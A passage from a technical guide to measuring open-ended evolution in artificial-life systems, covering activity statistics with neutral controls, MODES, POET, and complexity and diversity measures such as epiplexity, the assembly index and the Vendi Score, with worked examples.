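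When Channon tried the median, Geb's activity relative to the control appeared bounded. He didn't trust this result any more than the positive one, since both used the same drifting control. He therefore reset the control after every snapshot, making it a copy of the real population and its activity history, and let it evolve at random until the next snapshot. In later studies with resetting, Geb passed the test with the median too.

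Some independent evidence suggests that the improved test is hard to game. Channon describes experiments from 2005 in which Stout and Spector tried to get a class 3 result from systems that nobody would call lifelike, using random drift, fixed goals and goals that changed at regular intervals. None of these systems passed, and Stout and Spector credited much of this to subtracting the control from each component.

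### The MODES toolbox

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, point out a remaining problem with the median: it still grows without limit when just over half of the components are useful but never change. They also think that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has been mostly unproductive, and prefer to measure how strongly a system shows each of several properties.

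The MODES toolbox replaces the neutral control with a persistence filter. At some generation, the evaluator gives every organism a tag, which its offspring inherit. After t more generations, the evaluator checks which tags remain. Only organisms with living descendants pass the filter.

Choosing t is a compromise. In a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms without selection, it takes a median of 2N generations for all the organisms to descend from one member of the starting population. With 1,000 organisms, that is 2,000 generations. Selection shortens this considerably, and Dolson and colleagues found that setting t equal to the population size usually filtered well enough.

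The evaluator also removes the parts of a genome that do nothing, by disabling each site in turn and keeping it only if the organism's fitness drops. Without this step, two genomes that differ only in useless code would count as two components.

The toolbox then calculates four measures from the survivors:

- **Change** is the number of surviving components that were not among the survivors at the previous checkpoint.
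- **Novelty** is the number that were not among the survivors at any earlier checkpoint.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of useful sites in any surviving genome.
- **Ecology** is the Shannon entropy of the survivors, which rises when there are more kinds and when they are more equally common.

Suppose that three checkpoints have these survivors:

| Checkpoint | Survivors | Change | Novelty |
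|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | – | – |
| 2 | A, D, E | 2 (D and E) | 2 (D and E) |
| 3 | B, D, F | 2 (B and F) | 1 (F) |

B counts towards change at the third checkpoint because it was missing from the second, but it isn't novel. If a system alternates between {A, B} and {C, D} forever, change is 2 at every checkpoint. Novelty is 2 the first time C and D appear and 0 from then on. Someone who measured only change would think the system was endlessly active.

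Something very like this happened in the team's own tests on NK landscapes, artificial problems where an organism is a string of bits and the value of each bit depends on K others. The standard version had 20 bits, K = 3 and 200 organisms. One variant added fitness sharing, which penalises organisms for being similar to each other. This variant raised change but had no clear effect on novelty at the end of the run, presumably because the population kept returning to genomes it had already found. It was also the only variant that reliably raised ecology.

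The measures also gave sensible results in Avida, a digital world similar to Tierra. When programs were rewarded only for copying themselves efficiently, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as they shed unnecessary code. When they also earned extra processor time for solving logic problems, complexity kept increasing. Change and novelty were almost identical, so there was little cycling.

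More worryingly, doubling the mutation rate on the NK landscape was the only change that raised novelty at the end of the run, and it sharply reduced complexity. Dolson and colleagues explain that with so much mutation, new lineages can survive past the filter by drift alone. But this is the meaningless novelty that a filter is supposed to remove. Channon similarly objects that persistence can't replace a neutral control, because the control is meant to exclude persistence unrelated to usefulness. Dolson and colleagues see letting some drift through as mostly an advantage, since drift can matter in evolution, but they also suggest applying the persistence filter and the neutral control in turn. That seems right where it is practical, especially for a run with high novelty and falling complexity.

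The measures are perhaps most useful for comparing versions of one system. Lisa Soros used an early form of them on Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must find a place matching their own colours before they can reproduce. She removed three suspected requirements for open-ended evolution, including the need to meet a minimum standard before reproducing. According to Dolson and colleagues, her results strongly suggest that change and novelty in Chromaria depend on all three.

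### POET and problems worth solving

An evaluator can also filter by usefulness without waiting to see what survives. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses along with simulated two-legged walkers that learn to cross them. The courses contain gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET periodically mutates its courses, discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and keeps the most novel of the rest. It also tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

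*Enhanced POET* (2020), from the same group, introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against all the agents the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and if the system later solves it. If a run creates ten courses, but old agents can already cross four of them and no agent ever learns to cross another three, ANNECS goes up by three.

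The group plotted the count for both versions of POET. The two counts rose at a similar rate at first, but the original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000. The original describes each course with a few fixed settings, such as the width of the gaps. The enhanced version generates the terrain with a small neural network, so it can produce a much wider range of shapes.

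ANNECS handles cycling well, since an old course that comes back is too easy for the archived agent that solved it and so isn't counted again. But ANNECS can never go down, so the slope of the curve matters more than its height. It also counts a slightly different hill the same as a wholly new kind of obstacle. Without a neutral control, an evaluator can't tell how much of the growth comes from POET's selection of courses and how much a random supply of solvable courses would have produced.

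### Channon's five steps

Channon's 2024 procedure combines the older statistics into a test for Tokyo Type 1 open-ended evolution, which is the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The evaluator stops at the first failure.

1. **Calculate total activity without a control.** If it levels off, the system has failed, and there is no need to build a control. Among self-contained systems, only life on Earth, Geb and a computational ecosystem by Pichler had passed.
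2. **Build a neutral control.** Reset it after each snapshot and calculate normalised activity for every component.
3. **Classify the run.** Total and median normalised activity must both grow without bound, and new activity must stay positive. Geb was the only artificial system to have managed this.
4. **Raise the limits.** Since memory limits diversity in any computer, the evaluator increases the memory or the maximum population and checks whether the ceiling on diversity or complexity rises too.
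5. **Measure how fast the ceiling rises.** A system whose complexity grows very slowly with extra resources will never get far in practice.

Geb passes the fourth step but does poorly on the fifth, because its complexity grows only with the logarithm of its resources. Channon imagines enlarging Geb's world from 6,400 organisms to 6.4 quadrillion. If the same trend held, the most complex organism would have about 53 active genes, compared with about 20,000 genes in a nematode worm.

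Another drawback of Geb is that, after the early stages of a run, observing what its organisms have evolved to do becomes less and less practical. This matters more to an evaluator who wants to know what a system is doing. The statistics can show that useful components keep appearing, but not what they are useful for. Channon recommends examining the evolved behaviours as well, partly because this might reveal a flaw in the test, and he calls for systems whose behaviour people can readily see.

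### Recent uses

In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves with mutations. The researchers ran it 20 times for two million steps each. Total activity appeared unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight.

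With the neutral control, normalised activity levelled off or declined in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. Eight runs that had looked promising on the simpler test therefore failed the full one.

Normalised activity even became negative, probably because many genes come and go in the real run but last longer in the control, like component S in the example above. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that most components exist only in the control, where random selection allows more diversity. That can't be the whole explanation, since their formula includes only components present in the real run.

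Channon and colleagues report that new activity stayed positive in several versions of Genelife, an extension of Conway's Game of Life in which each live cell carries a genome. This meets one, but not all, of the conditions for class 3. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a paper on a system of lifelike moving patterns, follows Stepney and Hickinbotham in focusing on the mechanisms that produce novelty. It does not try to quantify open-endedness.

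### The choice of component

All these statistics depend on what counts as a component, and Bedau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a system could belong to one class at the level of genes and another at the level of organisms. In the Tree of Life Simulation, a component is a single inherited value, such as a speed of 3, so a new combination of old values isn't counted, even if it amounts to a new way of life. The list of components also leaves out the inherited sensors that agents use to detect prey, where one might expect an arms race to appear. De Pinho and Sinapayen say that the simulation might pass at the level of individuals or species.

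López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) generalise this criticism in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*. They argue that researchers have to choose components in advance and do so arbitrarily, and that the statistics don't register when a component acquires a new function. For example, if a gene that used to help an organism move starts helping it hunt, its counter carries on as before.

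They also say that MODES applies only to specific systems and that some of its measures make sense only in Avida. The tests on NK landscapes and the work on Chromaria show that this goes too far, but MODES is still hard to apply to some systems. Its complexity measure needs a genome whose sites an evaluator can disable one by one, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a language-model agent that rewrites its own instructions.

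Their alternative, Ω, needs no components. They developed it on random Boolean networks, which are sets of on-off switches that control each other through randomly chosen rules. Such a network often settles into a repeating cycle of states, and some variants move from one cycle to another. For a run of T steps,

Ω = (1/T²) × Σ (time spent in a cycle × length of the cycle)

where the sum covers each period that the network spends in a cycle. Ω goes to zero for a network that stays in one cycle of fixed length as T increases, and it is zero for one that never repeats itself.

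But the formula does little to detect novelty. In a run of 1,000 steps, a network that stays in one cycle of length 50 scores 1,000 × 50 / 1,000² = 0.05. A network that visits ten different cycles of length 50, for 100 steps each, gets the same score. The times can't add up to more than T, so Ω can't exceed the longest cycle's length divided by T, however many cycles the network visits.

López-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that Ω still requires the evaluator to specify the variables and states in advance, and that a high score doesn't show that anything adaptive has happened. The arbitrary choice has moved from the components to the description of the system's state.

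### The cost of a control, and the end of the run

Building a neutral control takes a lot of work because the researcher has to find every point where selection acts and replace it with a random choice. This is manageable in a small simulation but would be much harder in a community of language-model agents, where selection includes people deciding which skills to install.

The interval between resets also matters. If it is too long, the control drifts, as it did in Geb. If it is very short, the control has little time to lose the components that selection is preserving, so even useful ones will get little credit. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with several intervals to see whether the class changes.

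A finite record also limits claims of "unbounded" activity. Channon reported in 2001 that Maley had claimed unbounded activity for two models after examining only their initial growth. One of the models also had less new activity than its control. Most researchers still judge by eye whether a curve is levelling off, which left de Pinho and Sinapayen with eight unclear runs out of 20. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a ceiling. This is more consistent than judging by eye, but a slow rise and a distant plateau are still hard to tell apart.

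Channon advises stating how far the evidence goes. For Geb's original run, that would mean reporting that new activity remained positive for six million time steps in a population of up to 400.

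## Measure complexity

A run can keep producing useful components that are no more elaborate than the old ones, so evaluators often ask whether its artifacts are also becoming more complex. The answer depends on what they mean by complex. Take three strings, each made of 80 instructions from a language with 32 possible instructions:

- **The repeated string** is the same instruction 80 times.
- **The random string** is 80 instructions picked by chance.
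- **The program** is a working self-copier, like the one Ray wrote for Tierra.

Several standard measures rank the random string as the most complex, although most people would choose the program because its parts work together to do something.

### Entropy and compressed size

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its symbols. If symbol k makes up a share p_k of the string, then

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

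An evaluator only has to count symbols to compute it. The repeated string scores 0 bits per instruction. The maximum is log₂ 32, or 5 bits, but a random string of 80 instructions averages about 4.7 because it is so short. The program uses some instructions more than others, so it might score 4.

Entropy does not depend on order, so shuffling the program's instructions would leave H unchanged, even though it would almost certainly break the program. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (Bieniawski, 2026) gives the example of 01010101 and 00011101, which both score 1 bit per symbol although only the first is a simple pattern.

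Kolmogorov complexity does take account of order. It is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed computer U output the string x:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

The repeated string has a short description, "print this instruction 80 times". The random string is 80 × 5 = 400 bits long and almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. The length of the working program's shortest description is somewhere between the two, or close to the random string's if the program's code contains little repetition.

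No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) for every string, so evaluators compress a file and use its size as an upper bound. Random noise scores highest on this measure, so a run's score rises if a higher mutation rate fills its programs with junk. A compressor also misses any pattern it wasn't built to find. For example, a short program can generate a million pseudorandom bytes, so their K is small, but a ZIP file of them will still be about a megabyte.

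Compressed size can be useful when nobody tries to maximise it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) searches Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant. It uses a compression ratio alongside evolutionary activity and a measure of how matter is distributed at several scales. The search looks for varied combinations of these values rather than the highest ones, so noise would occupy only one region of the results.

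### Separating structure from noise

In 1988 Charles Bennett suggested looking at computing time instead of length. The logical depth of a string is the least time in which a program close to the shortest possible length can produce it:

depth_s(x) = min{ time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

Here s is the number of extra bits allowed. The repeated string is shallow because printing it takes very little time. The random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole string and prints it. The working program is probably shallow too, because a description of it is unlikely to be much shorter than its 400 bits.

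By contrast, listing a million such programs in the archive of a whole run takes 400 million bits, while the simulator, the first program and the random seed that produce the archive might take 10 million. Recovering the archive from this shorter description requires rerunning the entire evolution, so the archive is deep unless someone finds a faster way to compute it.

Depth depends on K, so nobody can compute it in general. It can also be high when a long computation achieves nothing. A program that scrambles a number a billion times before writing each line of a long file would produce a file that looks like noise but, as far as anyone could tell, is deep.

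Sophistication tries to measure only the structured part of a string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version:

nsoph_c(x) = min{ K(S) : K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c }

S is a set of strings that includes x, |S| is the number of strings in it, and c is a small tolerance. The condition means that x is a typical member of S, so even if you know S, you can't specify x more briefly than by giving its position in a list of S's members. The score is the length of the shortest description of such a set. The random string belongs to the set of all strings of 80 instructions, which has a very short description. The repeated string can be the only member of its set, which is also easy to describe.

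The program's score depends on how much pattern it contains. If it has loops and matching labels, a suitable set takes longer to describe, and the program ranks first. If nothing in it can be compressed, it counts as a random string, even though it works. Effective complexity, a closely related measure proposed by Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is the length of a description of an object's regularities, leaving out its incidental details.

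Finzi and colleagues also point out that nobody can prove a particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, usually no more than a few thousand. This follows from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. So although sophistication is helpful for thinking about complexity, an evaluator can't calculate it for the artifacts of a run.

### What a limited observer can learn

Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with a fixed budget, called epiplexity. Among all the models that run within a time limit T, they choose the model P* that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

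P* = the model P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the model in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the observer has the model. For P*, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure that this observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

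Nobody can search every model, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks. Their quicker method takes the loss on each batch of data when the network first sees it, subtracts the loss that the fully trained network has on the same batch, and adds up the differences. Suppose an evaluator does this for large collections of strings like the three above (the losses are invented, and the final loss is the same for every batch):

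| Data | Loss on successive batches | Sum above final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated strings | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Random strings | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Working programs | 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 2 | 8 |

The network learns the repeated strings immediately and learns nothing from the random ones. It keeps learning from the programs, so they score highest.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that all update by one simple rule. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. On rule 54, which mixes order with unpredictability, the models improved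 slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

The quicker method is not guaranteed to be accurate. A more rigorous one typically takes two to ten times as long and gives lower values, but the two mostly rank datasets similarly. An evaluator also has to hold computing power and the amount of data constant, because epiplexity generally rises with both. The order of the data also matters. Chess records had higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves, probably because the model then had to work out how the game had reached that position.

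Epiplexity, like the learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues, depends on what an observer could learn from a run. It doesn't measure whether the structure is useful to the organisms, so an elaborate but pointless pattern can score well.

### Counting the sites that selection holds fixed

Christoph Adami's physical complexity comes closer to measuring usefulness because it is computed from a whole population instead of one string. Mutation can change any site in a genome, but selection keeps removing the harmful changes. Sites that stay the same across the population are therefore likely to matter.

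For a genome of L sites, the evaluator lines up the genomes and calculates the entropy H_i of each site across the population. With logarithms to the base of the number of possible instructions, a fixed site scores 0 and a completely random one scores 1. Then

C = L − Σ H_i

Suppose a genome has 100 sites, of which 60 are the same in every member of the population and 40 vary at random. The entropies of the sites sum to 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40, so the physical complexity is 100 − 40 = 60 sites.

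Measuring complexity by compressed size would give the random part a higher score than the fixed part. With 32 possible instructions, each instruction takes 5 bits. A compressor could store the 60 fixed instructions once for all 1,000 genomes, in 60 × 5 = 300 bits. It would have to store the 40 random instructions separately for each genome, which would take 40 × 5 × 1,000 = 200,000 bits, or more than 99.8% of the file.

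A single string has no physical complexity, so the ranking of our three strings depends on their environment. Where only strings that copy themselves survive, the program's essential sites stay fixed and add to its score. In an environment that rewarded only repetition, the repeated string would score 80. In either environment, the random string's sites would drift and it would score close to zero. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) applied the measure to Avida and found that selection in a constant environment increased physical complexity.

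The measure fails most seriously when genomes are similar because of shared ancestry rather than selection. If one random genome of 100 sites has just been copied 1,000 times, every site is identical across the copies and C is 100, even though no selection has occurred. A neutral control with the same pattern of ancestry would reveal this, because it would also score high.

Sites that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Suppose two sites must hold the same instruction, but it can be any of the 32. Each site looks random on its own, so the formula does not count the match that selection enforces. Small samples inflate the score. With only 100 genomes, the example above would score about 62 instead of 60. Genomes of different lengths are also hard to align, which is one reason to use the MODES approach of disabling sites one at a time.

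### The assembly index and its critics

Assembly theory is a proposal for recognising the products of evolution by how many steps it takes to build them. The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object from basic parts, when anything already made can be reused. For example, 01010101 takes three steps (01, then 0101, then the whole string), while 00011101 takes six. Our repeated string takes seven, building up through lengths 2, 4, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The random string takes about 76 because almost nothing in it recurs, so this index also ranks noise as the most complex.

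The theory deals with this by counting copies as well. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, give the formula for a collection of N objects, where a_i is the index of each kind of object and n_i is the number of copies:

A = Σ e^(a_i) × (n_i − 1) / N

In a collection of 100 objects, 50 copies of an object with index 10 contribute about 10,800, while a single object with index 76 contributes nothing, on the reasoning that chance might produce one intricate molecule but not the same one repeatedly. Kempes and colleagues, who include the theory's leading developers, report that only living samples have so far contained molecules with an index above 15.

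This works less well in a digital world like Tierra, where programs copy all their instructions, including useless ones. A self-copying program carrying 40 random instructions could have a high index and a thousand identical descendants.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues argue in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco et al., 2024) that the assembly index adds nothing to existing compression methods. They say it equals the size of an object's smallest grammar, which is the smallest set of joining rules that rebuilds the object. They place it in the Lempel–Ziv (LZ) family of compressors, which also underlies ZIP files. They also cite evidence that some crystals formed without living things exceed the proposed threshold for life.

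Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024) also criticise assembly theory in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy*. They report a correlation of 0.874 between the assembly index and the LZW compressor on molecules, and say that compressors separate organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index does. They attribute the separation to the length of the molecules, which they say the theory's developers failed to control for. They also argue that the index converges to Shannon entropy for long strings.

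Kempes and colleagues reply with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc have the same entropy but indices of 4 and 5. Seven joining steps can build a run of 128 identical letters, whereas seven steps of LZW reach only 28. They also prove that computing the index is NP-complete for strings, which means that the time any known exact method needs can grow exponentially with the string's length. LZW and entropy are quick to compute, so neither can be equivalent to the index unless P = NP.

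They also defend the index as a physical quantity, which chemists can estimate by breaking up molecules in a mass spectrometer. They imagine a molecule that encodes the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can compute those digits, but it doesn't help to assemble the molecule in a world without computers.

Work from 2026 has settled part of the dispute, at least for strings. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) confirms that the index equals the size of the smallest grammar of this kind and that finding it is NP-complete. Bieniawski then compared eight compression algorithms with the index on 408 strings. On varied two-symbol strings of length 30, the best algorithm overestimated the index by 7.5% on average, and an LZ-type algorithm by 31%. For a string of 64 zeros, whose index is 6, the LZ-type algorithm gave 18.

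Bieniawski's results also show that correlations can mislead when strings differ in length. On two-symbol strings chosen to be as complex as possible for their length, the LZ-type algorithm's ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the index. After he controlled for length, the correlation was about zero. Much of the 0.874 correlation for molecules could also come from differences in size.

Zenil's group is right that the assembly index of a string is the size of a compressed description. Kempes and colleagues allow that it may be equivalent to some optimal form of compression. But they are right that it differs from entropy and from the size of a ZIP file, even if the measures agree on very long strings. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) uses compressors to put upper and lower bounds on the index, but still maintains that assembly theory and algorithmic complexity have different purposes.

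The dispute matters less for software than for chemistry, because an evaluator who has the full text of every program doesn't need a quantity that a mass spectrometer can measure. The index is a reasonable choice for studying how much a system reuses its parts, and a good grammar compressor will usually estimate it closely.

### Multi-Scale Path Divergence

Some systems have no genomes to compare, and what interests researchers is how their parts move. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, propose a measure for these, known as MSPD. The calculation has three steps:

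1. Record how each particle or patch of matter moves during a short window of time.
2. Compare the movements in pairs and average the differences. If a share p of the particles moves in one way and the rest in another, and D is the distance between the two patterns of movement, the average is 2p(1 − p)D. With D = 1, an even split gives 0.5 and a 90–10 split gives 0.18.
3. Do this for every window, then measure how much the resulting series changes as it is smoothed over longer and longer periods.

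For example, suppose the averages over four windows are 1, 1, 3 and 3. Smoothing them in pairs gives 1 and 3, which loses nothing, so this round scores 0. Smoothing again gives 2 throughout. The squared changes from 1 and 3 add up to 2, and dividing by 1² + 3² = 10 gives 0.2. If both rounds have equal weight, MSPD is the mean of 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). A series of 2, 2, 2, 2 scores 0, because MSPD rewards variety of movement only when that variety changes between windows.

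Akhtyrchenko and colleagues first checked the measure on simulations with known answers. Stationary particles scored zero, while random motion and a single moving blob scored close to zero. Two groups with different but constant velocities also scored low. Particles that changed velocity at different times and blobs that split into groups scored highest. When all the particles changed velocity at once, the score was low because the time windows were too coarse to detect the change.

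They then used three artificial worlds: Flow-Lenia, Particle Life++ (in which a neural network controls how particles interact), and a family of cellular automata resembling the Game of Life. Settings optimised for MSPD scored higher than random settings in 9 of 10 comparisons in Flow-Lenia and all 7 in Particle Life++. A search of all 2¹⁸ rules for the cellular automata also found rules that scored well above random ones. These results mainly show that a search can raise the score. In Flow-Lenia, the team tested the settings on the same starting states and random events that the search had used, and they found that changing only the random events could alter a run as much as changing the rules.

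The team ran two further tests for a connection with something other than the score itself. In Flow-Lenia, states with more varied movement led to more divergent futures in all 10 optimised runs. In Flow-Lenia and Particle Life++, the team also disrupted the early spatial layout and then let the run continue. Optimised systems showed more lasting effects than random ones in 8 of 10 comparisons in Flow-Lenia and 6 of 7 in Particle Life++, but neither of these disruption results was significant at the usual 5% level. According to the abstract, all the main findings carry over to the other two worlds, but the team didn't try the disruption test on the cellular automata and excluded Particle Life++ from the test of divergent futures.

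Akhtyrchenko and colleagues leave several things for later, including tests with new random seeds and more runs. They also could not confirm that MSPD picks out the time scale at which particles' roles are clearest. Early runs comparing MSPD with neural-network scores of visual novelty, which they criticise as black boxes, were inconclusive. For now, MSPD is an explicit way to detect changing variety in movement, but there isn't enough evidence to use it as a general measure of complexity.

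### Choosing a measure

The choice should follow from the question, and it helps to write the question down before calculating anything.

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How evenly does an artifact use its symbols? | Shannon entropy | One string |
| How much storage does the record need? | Compressed size | A long file and a fixed compressor |
| How much does an artifact reuse its parts? | Assembly index or a grammar compressor | One string, preferably compared with others of equal length |
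| How much structure can a given observer learn? | Epiplexity | A large sample and a fixed computing budget |
| How much of the genome does selection preserve? | Physical complexity | Aligned genomes and a check for shared ancestry |
| Does the variety of movement change over several time scales? | MSPD | Tracked movements |

The table omits logical depth and sophistication because nobody can calculate them for a real run. They still help identify what a practical measure leaves out.

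### Why rising complexity does not show adaptation

Complexity can rise without selection. Suppose a self-copier needs at least 80 instructions, and every lineage starts at that minimum. In each generation a lineage gains or loses one instruction with equal probability, except that a lineage at the minimum can only gain one. The average length will be about 88 after 100 generations and 160 after 10,000, although longer programs have no advantage. Stephen Jay Gould argued similarly in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the lower limit of complexity, so it had more room to spread upwards than downwards.

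Adaptation can also make organisms simpler. In Tierra, a parasite of 45 instructions does well because it runs its host's copying code. An evaluator who treated shorter programs as a sign of decline would miss one of Tierra's most interesting results.

Abrahão and colleagues argue more generally that a single number is unlikely to quantify selection if it ignores the environment. Two identical programs have the same compressed size even if their code is useful in one environment and useless in the other. To attribute a rise in complexity to adaptation, an evaluator needs to show that the rise exceeds that in a neutral control and that the added parts help the organisms survive or reproduce in their environment.

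## Measure diversity

Diversity is a property of a set of programs, unlike complexity, which an evaluator can measure in a single program. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on testing language models, criticizes existing benchmarks for scoring each output in isolation, which means they don't penalize a model for writing the same good story a thousand times.

Three things make a set diverse. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, take their names from earlier work by Stirling:

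- **Variety** is the number of kinds.
- **Balance** is how evenly the artifacts divide among the kinds.
- **Disparity** is how much the kinds differ from one another.

Diversity depends on how many kinds of artifact a population has and how evenly the artifacts are spread among them. A single score can't report both separately, so very different populations can get the same score. For example, two hypothetical populations each have 100 artifacts of ten kinds. Population A has ten artifacts of each kind, while Population B has 91 of one kind and one of each of the other nine. A score that only counts kinds would be ten for both.

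### Hill numbers

Ecologists express diversity as an effective number of kinds, meaning the number of equally common kinds that would get the same score. The usual family of measures is named after the ecologist Mark Hill:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Here p_i is the share of the population that belongs to kind i, and the order q sets how much rare kinds count. Three orders cover most uses:

- **Richness (q = 0)** is the number of kinds, however rare.
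- **The exponential of Shannon entropy (q = 1)** is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). The general formula divides by zero at q = 1, so this is its limit.
- **Inverse Simpson (q = 2)** is 1 / Σ p_i².

In population A every share is 0.1, and all three measures give 10. In population B the entropy is −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.50, and exp(0.50) is about 1.65. The squared shares add up to 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829, and 1/0.829 is about 1.21. The table also includes a population C, which has two kinds with 50 artifacts each.

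| Population | Richness | Exponential Shannon | Inverse Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains every Hill number as the reciprocal of an average share. If we pick artifacts at random from B and record the share of the population that each one's kind holds, the arithmetic mean of those shares is 0.829. Inverse Simpson is the reciprocal of this mean. The other two orders use the harmonic mean (q = 0) and the geometric mean (q = 1), which give small shares more influence.

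If B turned into C, richness would fall from 10 to 2 while the other two measures rose. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) points out that this can happen when a community loses rare species and the remaining ones become more even. Both trends are correct. Richness is the better measure for spotting the first appearance of something like a parasite, and inverse Simpson shows whether a few kinds have taken over. Reporting both takes almost no extra work.

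It's also better to report the effective number than the entropy, which the ecology measure in MODES uses. Population A has an entropy of 3.32 bits, and a population with twenty equally common kinds has 4.32. The second population has twice as many kinds, but its entropy is only 30% higher.

Richness depends heavily on sample size. Ten artifacts drawn at random from B contain 1.9 kinds on average, although B has 10. Their inverse Simpson averages about 1.22, close to the true 1.21, because the rare kinds hardly affect it. An evaluator comparing two checkpoints should therefore draw samples of the same size from each, or estimate how many kinds the samples missed.

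### When the kinds resemble each other

Hill numbers treat any two kinds as either identical or completely different. If A's ten kinds were programs that differed from each other by only one instruction, a score of 10 would be far too high.

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a correction in 2012. The evaluator supplies a matrix Z, in which Z_ij is the similarity of kinds i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). At order 1, the diversity is

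exp(−Σ p_i ln (Zp)_i), where (Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

The term (Zp)_i is the average similarity between kind i and an artifact picked at random, so it measures how typical kind i is. If the similarity between any two different kinds is zero, (Zp)_i equals p_i and the formula reduces to the ordinary Hill number.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doesn't require the evaluator to sort artifacts into kinds at all. It needs only a similarity for each pair of artifacts, with 1 for an artifact and itself. For n artifacts these values form an n × n matrix K, and

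Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n. Roughly, each eigenvalue gives the share of the population that lies along one of several independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares p_i in the entropy formula. (The similarity function must never produce negative eigenvalues, a condition called positive semidefiniteness.) The score runs from 1, when all the artifacts are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

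Suppose that A's ten kinds are all 0.9 similar to one another. Merging identical artifacts doesn't change the score, so we can reduce the 100 × 100 matrix to a 10 × 10 one with 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.09 everywhere else. One eigenvalue is 0.1 + 9 × 0.09 = 0.91, and the other nine are each 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. These eigenvalues equal the shares of the ten kinds in B, so A's Vendi Score is also about 1.65.

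| Population | Similarity between kinds | Vendi Score | Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 0.5 | 5.35 | 1.82 |
| A | 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| B | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

A score of 1.65 could therefore mean that one kind has almost eliminated nine very different ones, or that ten near-identical kinds are equally common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to every order q, as with Hill numbers, but the eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so the scores match at every order. The Leinster–Cobbold measure gives the two cases different values at order 1. An evaluator who uses the Vendi Score can tell them apart by also reporting the largest kind's share and the average similarity between kinds.

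Friedman and Dieng's main argument for the Vendi Score is that it takes into account whether features vary independently. Suppose programs are either long or short, and either resistant or vulnerable to parasites. Two programs have a similarity of 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one and 0 if they match on neither. One population has one program for each of the four combinations. Another has two long resistant programs and two short vulnerable ones. The Leinster–Cobbold measure gives 2 for both populations, because a program's average similarity to its population is 0.5 in both. The Vendi Score gives 2.83 for the first population and 2 for the second, which seems right.

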